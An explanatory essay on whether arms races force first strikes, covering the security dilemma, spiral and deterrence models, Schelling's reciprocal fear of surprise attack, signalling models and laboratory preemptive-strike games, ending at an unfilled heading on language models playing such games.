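# Does an arms race force a first strike, or do the rivals still have a choice?

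## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up weapons, or other technology that could decide a conflict, each in response to what the others have or may soon have. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles after the Second. Companies and governments now compete in a similar way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One side in such a race may launch a first strike, which is an attack made before the opponent has attacked, or release a technology before anyone knows whether it is safe. Leaders who do these things, or prepare to, often say that the competition left them no choice.

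The claim that a government had "no choice" but to strike first can mean three things. Taken literally, it means that no other option existed, which is hardly ever true, because a government can nearly always wait, negotiate or give way, even if it loses something by doing so. A more careful speaker might mean that other options existed but striking was best whatever the rival did. Game theorists call such an action a dominant strategy, and an actor who has one can ignore the rival's intentions. Very often, though, "no choice" means only that striking was best given what the leaders believed about the rival. They thought an attack was coming and preferred to attack first.

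Acting on such a belief can be reasonable, and the belief can even be right. But leaders who act on it aren't compelled to, because they would have acted differently if they had believed something else, and they can check their beliefs, argue about them, or change them when the rival does something reassuring. The word "forced" fits an actor with no other option or with a dominant strategy. Real cases are hard to judge largely because leaders may order the same attack whether they have a dominant strategy or are guessing out of fear.

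### The security dilemma

The fear behind such guesses is known as the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) began with groups that live side by side under no common authority. Each group worries that the others will attack or dominate it, so it is "driven", in Herz's word, to gather power to protect itself. That makes the others less safe, they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. A year later, the historian Herbert Butterfield put more weight on people's failure to grasp how threatening they look to the other side when they know their own intentions are peaceful. He called this the "irreducible dilemma".

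Both men make the predicament sound almost inescapable. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, define it by the decisions leaders must make. Leaders who see a rival arming must first judge whether the weapons are for defence or attack, and then respond with a show of strength or with reassurance. If they wrongly suspect the rival and confront it, they create hostility that neither side wanted, while wrongly trusting it exposes them to coercion. On this definition, the situation forces leaders to choose between two risky courses.

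The danger of the choice varies a great deal. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why, given so gloomy a picture, we are "not all dead". He defined the dilemma much as Herz had, as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably menaced every other country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis singled out two variables that make this effect stronger or weaker.

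The answer depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage, which involves two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on offence. If it does, rivals can probably avoid an arms race, because each can offset the other's additions with smaller ones of its own. The second is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to attack or to absorb the blow. This matters in a crisis because, if attacking is better, even a government that wants only what it already has will feel pressure to strike first.

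Jervis's other variable is whether offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones. Where they can, a country can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and a build-up of offensive arms gives warning. Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but all sides may still be secure |
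| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; arming gives warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case in the table. Jervis treats second-strike capability, meaning forces that survive an attack and can still retaliate, as equivalent to an advantage for defence. Nobody can stop a large nuclear attack, but launching one against a country that can still retaliate is pointless.

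The second variable is the shakier of the two. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", and Booth and Wheeler report that strategists mostly agree with him, because a shield is harmless only until its owner also carries a sword. Critics of American missile defence make the same argument, since a system that could intercept the few missiles left after an American first strike would make that strike more thinkable. Jervis concedes that no clean definition is possible but replies that comparison is enough. A fortress can shelter an attacking army, but it can't occupy anybody's territory. That seems right for fortresses but less helpful for land-based missiles, which he acknowledges serve both purposes.

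Leaders also act on the situation they think they are in. Jervis argues that European governments before 1914 behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world, although trenches and machine guns had already made the doubly stable one possible. But he thinks ignorance made the 1950s less dangerous, because American and Soviet leaders would have felt more pressure to use their bombers and missiles first if they had understood how vulnerable those weapons were.

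### Spirals, and the feeling of being forced

Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how rivals end up at war in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares them. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival in the hope of better behaviour. The rival, angry or scared, becomes more aggressive. The government decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries divided by minor differences end up in a confrontation. In the deterrence model, the government's mistake is to make concessions. The rival infers that threats work and demands more, and when the government finally means its warnings, the rival doesn't believe them.

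Firmness prevents war in one model and causes it in the other, so the right policy depends on which kind of rival a state faces. The handout adds that some aggressors don't know they are aggressors, and that conciliation may be safer with them. Understanding the security dilemma doesn't always prevent a state from misjudging its rival. In Jervis's view, the British of the 1930s were so alert to the danger of provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

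According to one of the handout's explanations for spirals, leaders tend to believe that circumstances, above all the other side's behaviour, compelled their own aggressive acts. They also assume that the other side knows this, so they read its hostile reaction as malice. Two governments can do this to each other at the same time, each sincerely saying that the other left it no choice. A government's sincere claim that it had no choice is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

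A spiral need not rest on a mistake. Charles Glaser's article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. A later set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes keeps the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and puts "tragic" spirals, which come from competition for security itself, in a separate category. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, goes further and describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifting power, technology or their own demands for security put that bargain out of reach. In such a case, the rivals had no chance of a radically better relationship. This is the strongest support the theory offers to a leader who claims to have had no choice, but it does not show that the leader had to attack, since rivals can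 live with a bad relationship for decades.

Jervis also gives a reason to be suspicious when people call a conflict a security dilemma. They are making a "no fault" argument, which is attractive politically and psychologically because nobody in particular is to blame.

### Striking sooner, or striking first

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes two motives for a first strike. A state launches a preemptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack and that hitting first is better than being hit. It launches a preventive strike when no attack is imminent but its rival is getting stronger, and it would rather fight now than later. Preemptive strikes are rare. International law accepts a truly preemptive strike as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

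The case for preventive war relies on the idea that a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

RAND reduces the decision to two quantities. The first is how certain it is that the enemy will attack if left alone. The second is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first (for a preventive strike, how much better it is to fight now than at a time of the enemy's choosing). The first quantity is a belief about what another government will do, and for a preventive strike that may be many years away. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. Yet Jervis also quotes him as saying that no government that regards war as inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy pick the moment. The two opinions differ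 because the second assumes that war is inevitable. In an essay on war and misperception, Jervis describes the same reasoning in a nuclear crisis, where leaders who come to see war as inevitable may then see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

### What "no choice" would mean in three games

Three small games show the differences exactly. In each, rivals A and B either hold back or strike. Each rival ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

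In the prisoner's dilemma each side would most like to strike a rival that holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by striking whether B holds back (4 against 3) or strikes (2 against 1), so striking is a dominant strategy. A leader who plays this game once can truthfully claim to be forced, although both sides would prefer mutual restraint to the mutual strikes that result. Jervis points out that when the game is repeated indefinitely, defection (here, striking) is no longer the only rational choice, because each side can make its future restraint depend on the other's.

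The assurance game goes back to Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together, unless one of them runs off after a rabbit:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A strikes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. Neither option is dominant, so "no choice" can only mean "I was sure they would strike". Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back and, for illustration, treat the ranks as amounts. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and striking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Suppose instead that a surprise attack would be a catastrophe, worth −10 to the victim rather than 1. Then A should hold back only if *p* is above 12/13, about 92 per cent, so a small doubt is enough to make striking the better option. Jervis makes the same point with the hunters.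 A man who will starve if he doesn't eat today may well chase the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his friends. The economist Thomas Schelling's armed householder and armed burglar, each afraid that the other will shoot, are in much the same position.

The two tables differ only in whether A would rather share restraint or exploit a rival who restrains himself, and that comparison is easy to leave out. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson listed what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered what would follow if neither did. Without that case, nobody could tell whether Britain should build whatever Russia did, or only if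 Russia was going to build.

In chicken, mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both:

| Chicken | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, the fear of an attack is a reason to give way. A leader who is certain that the rival will strike, and who strikes anyway, has chosen the worst outcome in the game. But "I have no choice" is useful to say, because a leader who convinces the rival that he cannot back down will probably get his way. A public claim of compulsion may therefore be a bargaining move, and historians have to treat it as one.

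Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who held that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Whether this rule leads to a strike depends on which game the leader is in. A leader who follows it strikes every time in the assurance game and never in chicken.

### Commitment, and the difference between attacking and racing

People also say that a side was too committed to stop, but commitment can mean several things, which have different effects. One is hostility towards the rival. A hostile side finds the rival's arms more threatening, so it thinks the rival is less likely to hold back. It also finds the rival's success more painful, so it values a shared peace less. Another is the stakes, meaning what a side thinks it could win or lose. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how bad it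 would be to lose the race. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates wrote, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

Earlier promises and plans, by contrast, can remove options or make them ruinous. After the First World War, France pledged to protect allies in Eastern Europe. It could do so only by taking the offensive against Germany, so it needed an army that could attack even though the pledge was defensive. Such commitments may bind less than they appear to. Jervis notes that France did not intend to keep the pledge once Germany grew strong.

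The hydrogen bomb dispute was about building a weapon, which is not an attack on anyone. Premature deployment is not an attack either. It means releasing or using a risky technology before it is known to be safe, in order to stay ahead of a rival. But it shares some logic with a first strike. In both cases, the actor fears what will happen if it waits and the other side doesn't, and a small doubt that the other side will wait can outweigh a real preference for mutual restraint.

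A strike, though, is meant to damage the rival, while an unsafe technology that fails may hurt the side that released it along with everyone else, so deploying while the rival waits may not be the best outcome even for the side that deploys. The remedies also differ, because submarines that can retaliate give a rival a strong reason not to attack but don't make an untested system safer. Unlike a surprise attack, deployment can also happen in stages that others can watch. Jervis thinks that breaking one large transaction into many small ones makes cooperation easier, because each side risks little at each step. A government may still consider attacking first if it expects its rival's deployment to bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others.

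## Schelling's model of mutual fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two people who both want peace can reason their way into a fight. For example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to fire first. Schelling (1960) reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict*, beside a chapter on disarmament.

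By late 1957 the American Strategic Air Command had begun keeping up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. But crews on alert might take off because of a false alarm. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined American bombers setting out by mistake and meeting Soviet ones over the Arctic, where each fleet would take the other as proof of an attack. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of Schelling's paper, Schelling thought the superpowers were unlikely to choose a nuclear war but might well start one without meaning to.

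### Whether small fears multiply

Suppose each side is slightly tempted to strike first, but not enough to attack for that reason alone. Each side also fears that the other is tempted, that the other fears the same about it, and so on. Intuitively, these fears should strengthen each other until one side attacks, or as Schelling put it, "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the money are in the same position. Schelling tried several models to find out whether the fears still multiply when both sides reason correctly.

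Schelling first listed the fears one at a time. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks the householder simply wants to shoot, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he simply wants to shoot, and so on. The chance that he shoots would be 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which grows with each added fear. Schelling gave this up because each probability had to be guessed separately, so the formula couldn't explain how one fear produces the next, as he wanted it to.

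Schelling then set up a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has some fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps because its leader is irrational or because somebody launches the bombers by mistake. Both sides know both chances. He assumed that if mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both sides after they allow for the risk, they will choose it.

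If the chance is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both sides hold back and the danger stays at 0.2 each. If the chance is 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both are certain to attack. If one side is at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, the steadier side attacks in self-defence, and the more erratic side expects this and attacks too. The threshold is 0.5. Below it, fear adds nothing to the original danger, so a danger of 0.2 doesn't grow to 0.3 and then to 0.4. War is certain above the threshold.

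This happens because each side can work out what the other will do. If a known 20 per cent risk isn't enough to make the householder shoot, the burglar knows this and doesn't fear being shot in self-defence. The householder then has no reason to fear that the burglar will shoot out of fear, so the chain of fears never starts.

The result is the same when the two sides take turns. Schelling assumed some chance of an irrational attack at every turn and reasoned backwards from the last move. The risks add up over a long standoff. With a 5 per cent chance per turn, for example, the chance of an irrational attack passes one half after fourteen turns. But only the original risk accumulates, and the players' fear of each other's fear adds nothing to it. If the total is too high for either player, whoever moves first attacks at once. Otherwise, neither chooses to attack.

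Fears do multiply if the householder shoots out of nervousness. The more likely the burglar seems to shoot, the more nervous the householder gets and the more likely he is to pull the trigger, which makes the burglar more nervous in turn. Schelling pointed out that this is a theory of physiology, since nobody decides anything. He got a similar effect by modelling a committee that votes on whether to attack. Its members disagree about how much danger justifies an attack, and chance affects who turns up, so the probability of a majority for war rises steadily with the apparent threat.

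### Warning systems that make mistakes

Schelling's last model produces the spiral with rational leaders and is the closest of his models to the situation of 1958. Each side has a warning system that can fail in two ways, by missing a real attack or by mistaking a flock of seagulls for one. For a given amount of spending, a commander who reduces one kind of error increases the other. If his rival seems more likely to attack, the commander will launch on weaker evidence. That makes a false alarm more likely to start a war, so his rival is in more danger and will launch on weaker evidence too.

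The process may settle down or keep escalating, depending on how quickly false alarms increase as the commanders demand less evidence. It can also reverse, because a rival with a more sensitive warning system is harder to surprise. Attacking him by mistake would therefore hurt the attacker more, and this can outweigh the extra danger he poses. Where the process settles, both sides still prefer peace and neither would order an attack on purpose, but the chance of an accidental war has grown.

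Each commander sets his warning system to protect himself and ignores the danger this creates for the other, so both would be safer with less sensitive systems. If the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, the best agreement is to have no warning systems at all, provided that both value peace more than a successful surprise attack.

Wilson argues that this model, not game theory, gave nuclear strategy its idea of "stability". Schelling had trained as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s, building models in which national income is disturbed and then either settles or moves further and further from where it started. He used the same mathematics to analyse the two warning systems. In the simplest version, each commander reacts to the other's current settings without trying to predict how the other will respond.

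People often cite Schelling's chapter for more than it proves. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) credits him with the first clear statement of the argument that a small chance of facing an aggressive opponent can lead two sides, as each reasons about the other, to the outcome both wanted to avoid. Schelling presented this as an intuition to test, and it failed whenever he gave two calculating players a straight choice between attacking and waiting. It held when the players were frightened people or divided committees, or when they relied on error-prone alarms. He is partly responsible for the confusion, because early in the next chapter he calls the fear of coming second perhaps the main incentive to start a total war.

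### When striking becomes the better choice

In a footnote, Schelling gives the rule for where the dividing line between striking and holding back falls. It depends on how much a side loses by striking a rival who would have held back, and how much it loses by holding back when the rival strikes. A side does better by striking when the odds that its rival will strike are greater than the first loss divided by the second.

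Suppose a state values peace at 0, striking a rival who holds back at −40, being struck while holding back at −100, and a war in which both strike at −70. If the rival holds back, striking is 40 worse than holding back. If the rival strikes, striking is 30 better. If *q* is the chance that the rival strikes, holding back has an expected value of −100*q* and striking has an expected value of −40 − 30*q*, so striking is better only when *q* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. In the table, these numbers change one or two at a time.

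| | Peace | Strike first | Suffer a first strike | Both strike | Striking is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | −40 | −100 | −70 | 0.57 |
| Retaliation survives | 0 | −80 | −100 | −90 | 0.89 |
| Hostile actor | −30 | −40 | −100 | −70 | 0.25 |
| More hostile actor | −50 | −40 | −100 | −70 | Always better |
| More hostile actor, retaliation survives | −50 | −80 | −100 | −90 | 0.75 |

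In the starting case, a leader will strike only if he thinks his rival is more likely than not to attack. If the rival's weapons can survive a first strike and hit back, he must be nearly certain of an attack. Hostility lowers this threshold. A leader who hates his rival enough to value peace at −30 still prefers peace to any war, but he will strike if he thinks the chance of an attack is one in four. At −50, striking is a dominant strategy, meaning it is better for him whatever his rival does, so he is "forced" in the strict sense.

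The same arithmetic applies to a leader who does not hate his rival but expects peace to end in slow defeat as the rival grows stronger. He puts a low value on peace because of that forecast, which may be wrong.

In the last row, the rival can still retaliate after a first strike. The actor who values peace at −50 is therefore no longer compelled to attack, and strikes only if he thinks an attack on him is at least 75% likely. His hatred hasn't changed, but attacking now has much worse consequences for him.

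A peaceful rival who knows that striking is the other side's dominant strategy will strike too, because the probability of an attack is then 1, above the threshold of 0.57. Usually, however, he can't know what kind of rival he faces.

### A small chance of a hostile opponent

Baliga and Sjöström studied this uncertainty in a model of two countries deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which may be financial, political or moral, but not the other's. A country gains a little if it alone builds and loses a lot if only its rival does. Most governments would build only if they expected their rival to. A few, the hostile types, have costs so low that they would build whatever their rival did.

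A numerical example shows how this reasoning spreads. Suppose the gain from being ahead is 0.4, the loss from being behind is 10, and a government's cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. The 5 per cent of governments with costs below 0.4 always build. That 5 per cent chance of losing 10 gives governments with costs up to 0.88 a reason to build as well. The share that would build is now 11 per cent, which leads governments with costs up to about 1.46 to build too. The share then rises from 18 per cent to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and 100. Both governments are then certain to build, even though each thinks the other is very unlikely to be hostile and both would have preferred that neither built.

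Arming spreads only if there are always some governments slightly more reluctant to build than the last group that did. If hardly any governments had costs between 0.4 and 2, the hostile 5 per cent would frighten nobody else into building, and the process would stop at once. Baliga and Sjöström call the exact test the multiplier condition. For every possible cost *c*, the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less, multiplied by the loss from being behind, must be at least *c*. When this holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the hostile types are. When it fails and the gain from being ahead is small enough, restraint becomes possible, though mutual arming remains an equilibrium.

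Schelling found that fear does not multiply between rational players because in his game they all have the same known preferences, so there is no slightly more nervous player for it to spread to. Baliga and Sjöström note that fear does not spread in a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd with just two kinds of state either. The spiral also requires each country to be unsure what the other wants.

A small chance of meeting a fanatic can be enough to make peaceful governments arm, but only if they are very unsure of each other and their attitudes vary smoothly. We can't learn from the model how often real rivals are this unsure.

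### What talk can do, and who can spoil it

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk works, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and would say whatever helped bring that about. Each government sends either a conciliatory message or a threatening one. Normal governments send the conciliatory message and mean it. Very tough ones, including those that will arm regardless, send it too, hoping to arm against an unsuspecting rival. Fairly tough governments mainly want to do whatever the other side does, so they send the threatening message, which removes the doubt about what the other side will do.

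If two governments threaten each other, both recognise that neither is a fanatic, and neither arms. If one threatens and the other conciliates, both arm. If both conciliate, the normal governments do not arm, even though the other side may be lying. They accept this risk because the fairly tough governments would have sent threats, so only the very tough ones, which are rare, could be lying. If hostile types are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

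A rival that lies about its intentions is a real danger. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of the British one but had no intention of respecting the treaty. They also admit that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system, because the problem there isn't doubt about what the rival wants. Talk also doesn't help when the first-strike advantage is so large that each side would attack even a rival it expected to hold back. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) mention a model by Acharya and Ramsay in which communication might not defuse tensions at all.

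In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add a third party, a hawkish extremist who knows how aggressive the leader of country A is and can make a gesture that both countries see. Their examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 and the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised after that attack, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face the Indian forces.

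The gesture can work without hurting anybody. The extremist makes it when A's leader is a moderate who would normally hold back but would turn aggressive if he expected aggression from B. B's leader sees the gesture and becomes more aggressive, and A's leader, expecting this, does the same. The extremist's silence also does harm, because B's leader infers from it that A's leader probably isn't such a moderate, and the other kinds of leader A might have are on average more dangerous. Both countries would be better off without the extremist. Even A's own hawks would be, because they want B to hold back.

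Agreeing to ignore provocations is hard, because each leader may doubt that the other will keep the agreement, and a leader who doesn't react may look weak. In a laboratory test by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), hawkish messages from a third party made players more aggressive, largely regardless of what the sender stood to gain.

All this applies to assurance games. In chicken, the hawkish extremist has no influence, because frightening B into aggression would make A back down. A pacifist can have some influence by holding a peace rally in A, which makes B bolder and so persuades A's leader to back down. A's leader would prefer that the pacifist not hold the rally.

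### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

The usual argument for deterrence is that more destructive weapons make war less attractive and therefore less likely. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that whether this holds depends on how sure each side is of what the other will do. In the paper's model, two armed groups repeatedly choose whether to keep the peace or attack. A group may attack out of greed, because it expects to gain from surprising a peaceful rival, or out of fear, because attacking is better than waiting for a rival who is about to attack.

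If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can rely on each other to keep it as long as neither would gain by attacking first. Added weapons reduce that gain, so they always help keep the peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give each group its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. Neither group can now be sure that the other sees the situation the same way, so fear of being attacked also affects its decision, even when the errors are vanishingly small.

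For two identical sides, peace lasts only if each would lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than by waiting when the rival attacks. In the starting case of the numerical example, where lasting peace is worth 0, those losses are 40 and 30, so peace survives. If both sides then acquire weapons that make every kind of war worse, striking first is worth −50, a war in which both strike −90, and suffering a first strike −150. The losses become 50 and 60, and peace fails. Both sides have more to lose from war, but waiting is more frightening because the new weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack most. Striking is now the better choice once a leader puts the chance of attack above 0.45, down from 0.57.

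When the sides differ, the test compares the products of their losses. If one side is the hostile actor who values peace at −30 and the other is peaceful, the loss from a needless attack is 10 for the hostile side and 40 for the peaceful one, a product of 400. The loss from being caught unprepared is 30 for each, a product of 900. Because 900 is larger, peace fails, even though both sides prefer peace to any war.

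Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that moderately destructive weapons such as automatic rifles can destabilise a peace that nuclear weapons would strengthen. When an exchange would destroy both sides, striking first gains a side little, even if it fears an attack. This conclusion depends on their assumption that very large arsenals shrink the advantage of attacking first. The assumption would not hold for an arsenal that could destroy the other side's weapons before they were used.

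They also find that unequal strength can help prevent a first strike. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one has little to gain from launching one, so neither needs to rush to attack. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable, because inequality does not reduce the stronger side's greed. A promise of outside intervention, even if it comes late, can also help by making it less frightening to wait, though intervention also shortens the punishment an aggressor can expect. Intervention works best in wars where the victim of the first strike keeps falling further behind.

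### Making it safe to wait

Schelling's main remedy was to protect the weapons that would retaliate. He compared two gunfighters, either of whom can kill the other, with two who are each sure of living long enough to shoot back. In the second pair, neither gains by drawing first, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will. A country whose weapons can survive an attack also has less need to react quickly to an alarm that may be false, so protecting weapons slows the spiral in which each side becomes quicker to act on warnings.

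Schelling's model leads to the odd conclusion that weapons useful only for killing civilians are defensive, because they give their owner no reason to strike first, while accurate weapons aimed at enemy missiles are dangerous. Schelling thought Americans should be reassured if both sides had missile submarines that were hard to find, and perhaps shouldn't even wish to be the only side with them. An air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago would be a poor prospect, but one that saved a large fraction of American bombers might deter an attack on the city.

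Larger arsenals can also be safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave the country with fewer than 100, an attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the country has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Cheating on an arms agreement therefore becomes harder as the permitted numbers rise. Schelling thought this was enough to show that fewer weapons do not always mean less danger, though he called the example greatly simplified and didn't offer it as a strong argument for arms races.

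A country may also gain by giving up its ability to surprise. In Schelling's game, when one side has a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally and the other has a 0.2 chance, the steadier side attacks in self-defence, its rival anticipates this, and both get a payoff of 0. If the steadier side were visibly unable to achieve surprise, it would hold back and could expect a payoff of 0.08, and its rival would do better too. Schelling likened this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault; if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

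Agreements about alert systems are harder to arrange because inspectors can see radars and bombers, but not how much evidence a commander will demand before he launches. If one side cheats, the other may not find out until war begins. Schelling suggested working on the equipment instead, with the richer side perhaps paying to improve the other's warning system. But some technical improvements lead both sides to accept more false alarms. Two countries that also fear a third have less reason to relax.

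In the numerical example, a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike doesn't deter an actor who values peace below −80, or one who doesn't believe the retaliation will come. Nor is a force stabilising just because strategists call it that. Wilson found that Schelling knew little about how to build a secure retaliatory force when he wrote the 1958 paper, and that Albert Wohlstetter and other strategists attached his concept to basing and targeting proposals they had worked out years earlier.

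Making war more terrible may also encourage challenges that stop short of an attack. In the 2019 paper, Baliga and Sjöström model two countries that can each seize part of a disputed territory and dare the other to fight for it. The more terrible a war would be, the more each will concede to avoid one, so seizing territory becomes more tempting, and sometimes both try it at once. They suggest this may be why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin wasn't worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said it wasn't, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

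## First-strike games with people and with language models

Schelling worked out when two reasonable people would leave each other alone, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people really do. Psychologists and economists have run small games for money in which either player can strike first. More recently, researchers have had language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, play the leaders of rival states. The games are artificial, but a researcher can take away one player's power to strike and keep everything else the same, which a historian can't do.

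### Striking a stranger

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the preemptive strike game, in which two players each have some money. Either can pay a small amount to make the other lose a larger one, and whoever strikes first also disarms the opponent. If nobody strikes, both keep all their money. Striking never earns the striker anything, so greed can't explain it, which leaves fear and spite. Experimenters can tell these motives apart by removing one player's power to strike. The other player then has nothing to fear, so if he still strikes, he probably does it out of spite.

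An example with invented numbers shows how likely an attack must be before striking is the better choice. Suppose that the player who strikes first loses 1 point and the victim loses 10, and that if both try to strike, each is equally likely to be first. A player who waits loses 10 points if the opponent strikes and none otherwise. A player who tries to strike loses 1 point if the opponent waits, and an average of 5.5 if the opponent also tries to strike. By Schelling's rule, striking is the better choice when the chance of an attack is above about 18 per cent. Neither player has a dominant strategy, and two players who trust each other do best by waiting.

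Simunovic and colleagues found that the possibility of an attack was enough to make many players strike, even though neither side had an incentive to attack. A later study with 176 players, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), confirmed that players struck out of fear, not spite.

Whether these people were making a mistake by striking depends on how many others were likely to strike. *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on the experiments, describes staying passive as clearly the choice that earns the most. That is true for a player whose opponent will wait. But if a quarter of strangers strike, a player in the example above does better by striking too, and his suspicion is reasonable.

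*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. A deactivated player loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on, and can no longer hit back. Deactivation is therefore both a hostile act and a form of self-protection. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

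That result adds to Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a few truly hostile governments start the chain of fear. Abbink and de Haan's players feared hostile opponents even though the experiment found none, so the fear can begin as long as people believe such opponents exist.

In the laboratory, knowing that either player could attack was enough to lead some people, but not all, to strike first. Those who struck weren't strictly forced to, because they were acting on a guess about a stranger, and other people in the same position guessed differently or accepted the risk of not striking. The comparison with a harmless opponent shows that the strikes weren't just a result of some people being unpleasant.

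### Groups and hostility

States are groups, and groups may behave worse than individuals. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports that in earlier research people became greedier when they belonged to a group and more fearful when they faced one. Conflict between groups also makes people give up more for their own side, but researchers had struggled to find anything that reliably made people want to hurt the other side.

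*What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that systematically provoked such aggression. It attributes both retaliation and preemptive attacks to people's intention to defend their own group, which fits the results for pairs of individuals.

Disliking outsiders seems to matter less, at least between groups with no history of conflict. In the 2017 experiment, players were as likely to strike a member of their own group as a member of the other one. These were "minimal groups", formed on a trivial basis, and their members had no quarrel with each other, so the result is weak evidence about real enemies.

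More fear doesn't always make people strike more often. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) used a group version of the first-strike game and found that players facing a possible threat felt intense fear and hope, but their rate of striking did not change.

Laboratory rates of striking are not a sound basis for estimating how often leaders would strike in a nuclear crisis. Even a modest suspicion justifies a strike when a volunteer risks only a little money, but a president would need to be much surer, because a needless strike may start a war that destroys his own country. The experiments do show that fear alone can produce attacks, even when there is nothing to gain and there has been no false alarm.

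### Models that can attack or wait

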